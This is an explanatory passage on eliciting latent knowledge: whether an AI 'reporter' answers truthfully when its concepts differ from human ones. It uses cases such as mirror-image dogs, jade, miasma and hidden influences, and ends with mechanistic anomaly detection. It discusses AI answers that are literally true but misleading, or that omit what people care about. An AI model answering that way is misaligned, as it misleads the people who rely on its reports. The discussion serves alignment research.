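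In strange cases, the right answer may depend on what people want the concept for. Suppose a surgical robot turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs work and it looks healthy, but it will starve because it can't digest any food on Earth. Turning the dog around would have been harmless, and so would making a mirror image of the diamond. A reporter seems to need to know what we value about dogs and diamonds to tell that reflection matters only for the dog. But its training covered only plain facts, such as whether the diamond was in the vault. So either training on such facts can't produce a reporter that handles these cases, or the reporter gets information about human values from somewhere else.

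Critics reply that a reporter doesn't have to answer every question. It could answer "ambiguous" when a thief grinds the diamond to dust, and the system could choose only plans for which the answer is a clear "yes". They also question the assumption that the method always works. They find it plausible for questions with definite answers but not for cases where the concept itself no longer clearly applies, so they aren't surprised that the assumption leads to strange results. Defenders of the argument respond that a reporter can't recognise which cases are ambiguous without knowing what people care about.

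The replies are convincing for the glass copy, because nobody's values affect whether a piece of glass is a diamond. The argument also doesn't prove that repeating the method would cover all cases, since a reporter could keep adding one case at a time and never reach most of them. But the dog is still a difficulty, because "Will it be able to eat?" has a factual answer that would reveal the problem only if somebody thinks to ask. Deciding which facts to mention without being asked seems to require some knowledge of what people want.

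### Verdicts for four kinds of difference

Whether an answer in human words is truthful or honest depends on how the model's categories differ from ours and on which standard we use to interpret its states. The table applies the four standards to one example of each kind of difference. An answer is misleading if it is likely to give listeners a false belief about something that matters to them, even if the answer is literally true.

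| Answer | World's categories | Human concepts | Model's own concepts | Use or purposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recoding:** "The disc is black", from a network that stores "mine" and whose turn it is | Truthful and honest | Truthful and honest | Truthful and honest | Truthful and honest |
| **Refinement:** "The jade is still there", after it becomes nephrite | False if "jade" meant jadeite, otherwise true but misleading | Truthful and honest by the concepts of 1763 | True but misleading, because the model represents the change | Acceptable to a carver, misleading to someone who needs jadeite |
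| **Cross-cutting:** "The cup is green", of a bluish cup that the model classifies as vert | False, and honest only as an approximation | False, but an honest mistake | False, and honest only as an approximation | False, but an honest mistake if the state serves to predict colour words |
| **Missing counterpart:** "The deaths are random", when a category that people lack predicts them | False and dishonest | Passes as truthful and honest, because no human concept captures the omission | False and dishonest | Misleading if the pattern affects anything people care about |

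Recoding is the easy case because a correct translation loses nothing. The only danger is that training produces a reporter that doesn't use it.

Refinement is often harmless too. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that represents a chair as constantly changing fields. If someone asks whether this is the same chair as a minute ago, the AI should answer "yes", even though almost everything in its description has changed. It should answer "no" if someone has swapped in an identical one. Unlike the change from jadeite to nephrite, the changes in the chair's fields don't affect anything its owner wants to know.

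The jade example also shows a weakness of the human standard. An interpreter using the vocabulary of 1763 would label the model's states for jadeite and nephrite both as "jade", and so could not record that the answer had left something out. A century later, an interpreter could call the same answer a serious omission. The verdict on the model's honesty would have changed although neither the model nor its answer had. The world's own categories avoid this problem, but they might make the answer false in a way nobody in 1763 could have known. Each mineral is a more natural category than the two together, so if most of the stones people had called "jade" were jadeite, the word might have referred to jadeite all along, much as "fish" may never have referred to whales.

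For cross-cutting categories, it matters whether the model also represents the boundaries of the English categories. A language model that predicts how people use "green" might well represent that word's boundary. If it represents the cup as vert and also represents that English speakers would not call the cup green, then "green" is a poor choice of word and arguably dishonest, since "bluish green" was available. If it has no information about the English boundary, the nearest word is the best it can do.

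Human categories are sometimes worse than the model's. People once blamed disease on miasma, or bad air. Suppose that people who believe in miasma ask an AI that represents viruses whether miasma made ten guests ill at a party. Christiano and colleagues would intuitively want it to answer "yes" if the guests caught an infection there, because infection usually causes the pattern that people attribute to miasma, and "no" if someone poisoned them, though they consider the concept too vague to test a reporter fairly. The "yes" is false if "miasma" means bad air, but people would correctly infer from it that others might fall ill in the same way. It could still mislead them about the remedy, since they might open the windows but not wash their hands.

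When people have no similar category at all, Christiano and colleagues ask for less than full honesty. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7", but tiny machines of a kind unknown to people influenced his choice. Christiano and colleagues would accept "It was random" as the reason he said it. But they would reject "He learned it in school" as the reason Bob said that Paris is the capital of France if a machine had produced that answer. People already have an explanation for how Bob knows the capital, and here it would be false.

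This policy is reasonable if hidden events matter only when they have effects that people can recognise. But many small, apparently random influences could together steer Bob towards choices he would otherwise reject. A reporter that called each one random would be misleading about their combined effect. To avoid this, it would have to report that Bob's choices were leaning in one direction, but it would not have to explain the machines.

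People can also have a category that the model lacks, as with Wentworth's imaginary AI that reasons only about quantum fields. If this AI answered questions about a company by predicting what a person would say, it would be acting as a human simulator. It would still be honest as long as it presented the answer as a prediction of human judgement and not as a report of what it represents.

Researchers may be able to detect some hidden events without translating them. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from the usual reason a model predicts that the diamond will stay on camera, which is that diamonds stay where they are unless something moves them. If the model later predicts the same video for a different reason, researchers can treat the prediction as suspicious even if they can't say what that reason is. This would catch the glass copy, and it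 might catch a theft that relied on physics nobody understands. It would also help with borderline objects. People might disagree about whether a strawberry that an AI assembled atom by atom was real, but its history would clearly differ from that of a strawberry grown on a plant.

The centre did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation. Researchers would also have to decide when two explanations count as the same. An explanation in terms of atoms would be different for every day in the vault, but one as broad as "something kept the picture unchanged" would apply to both the diamond and the glass copy.
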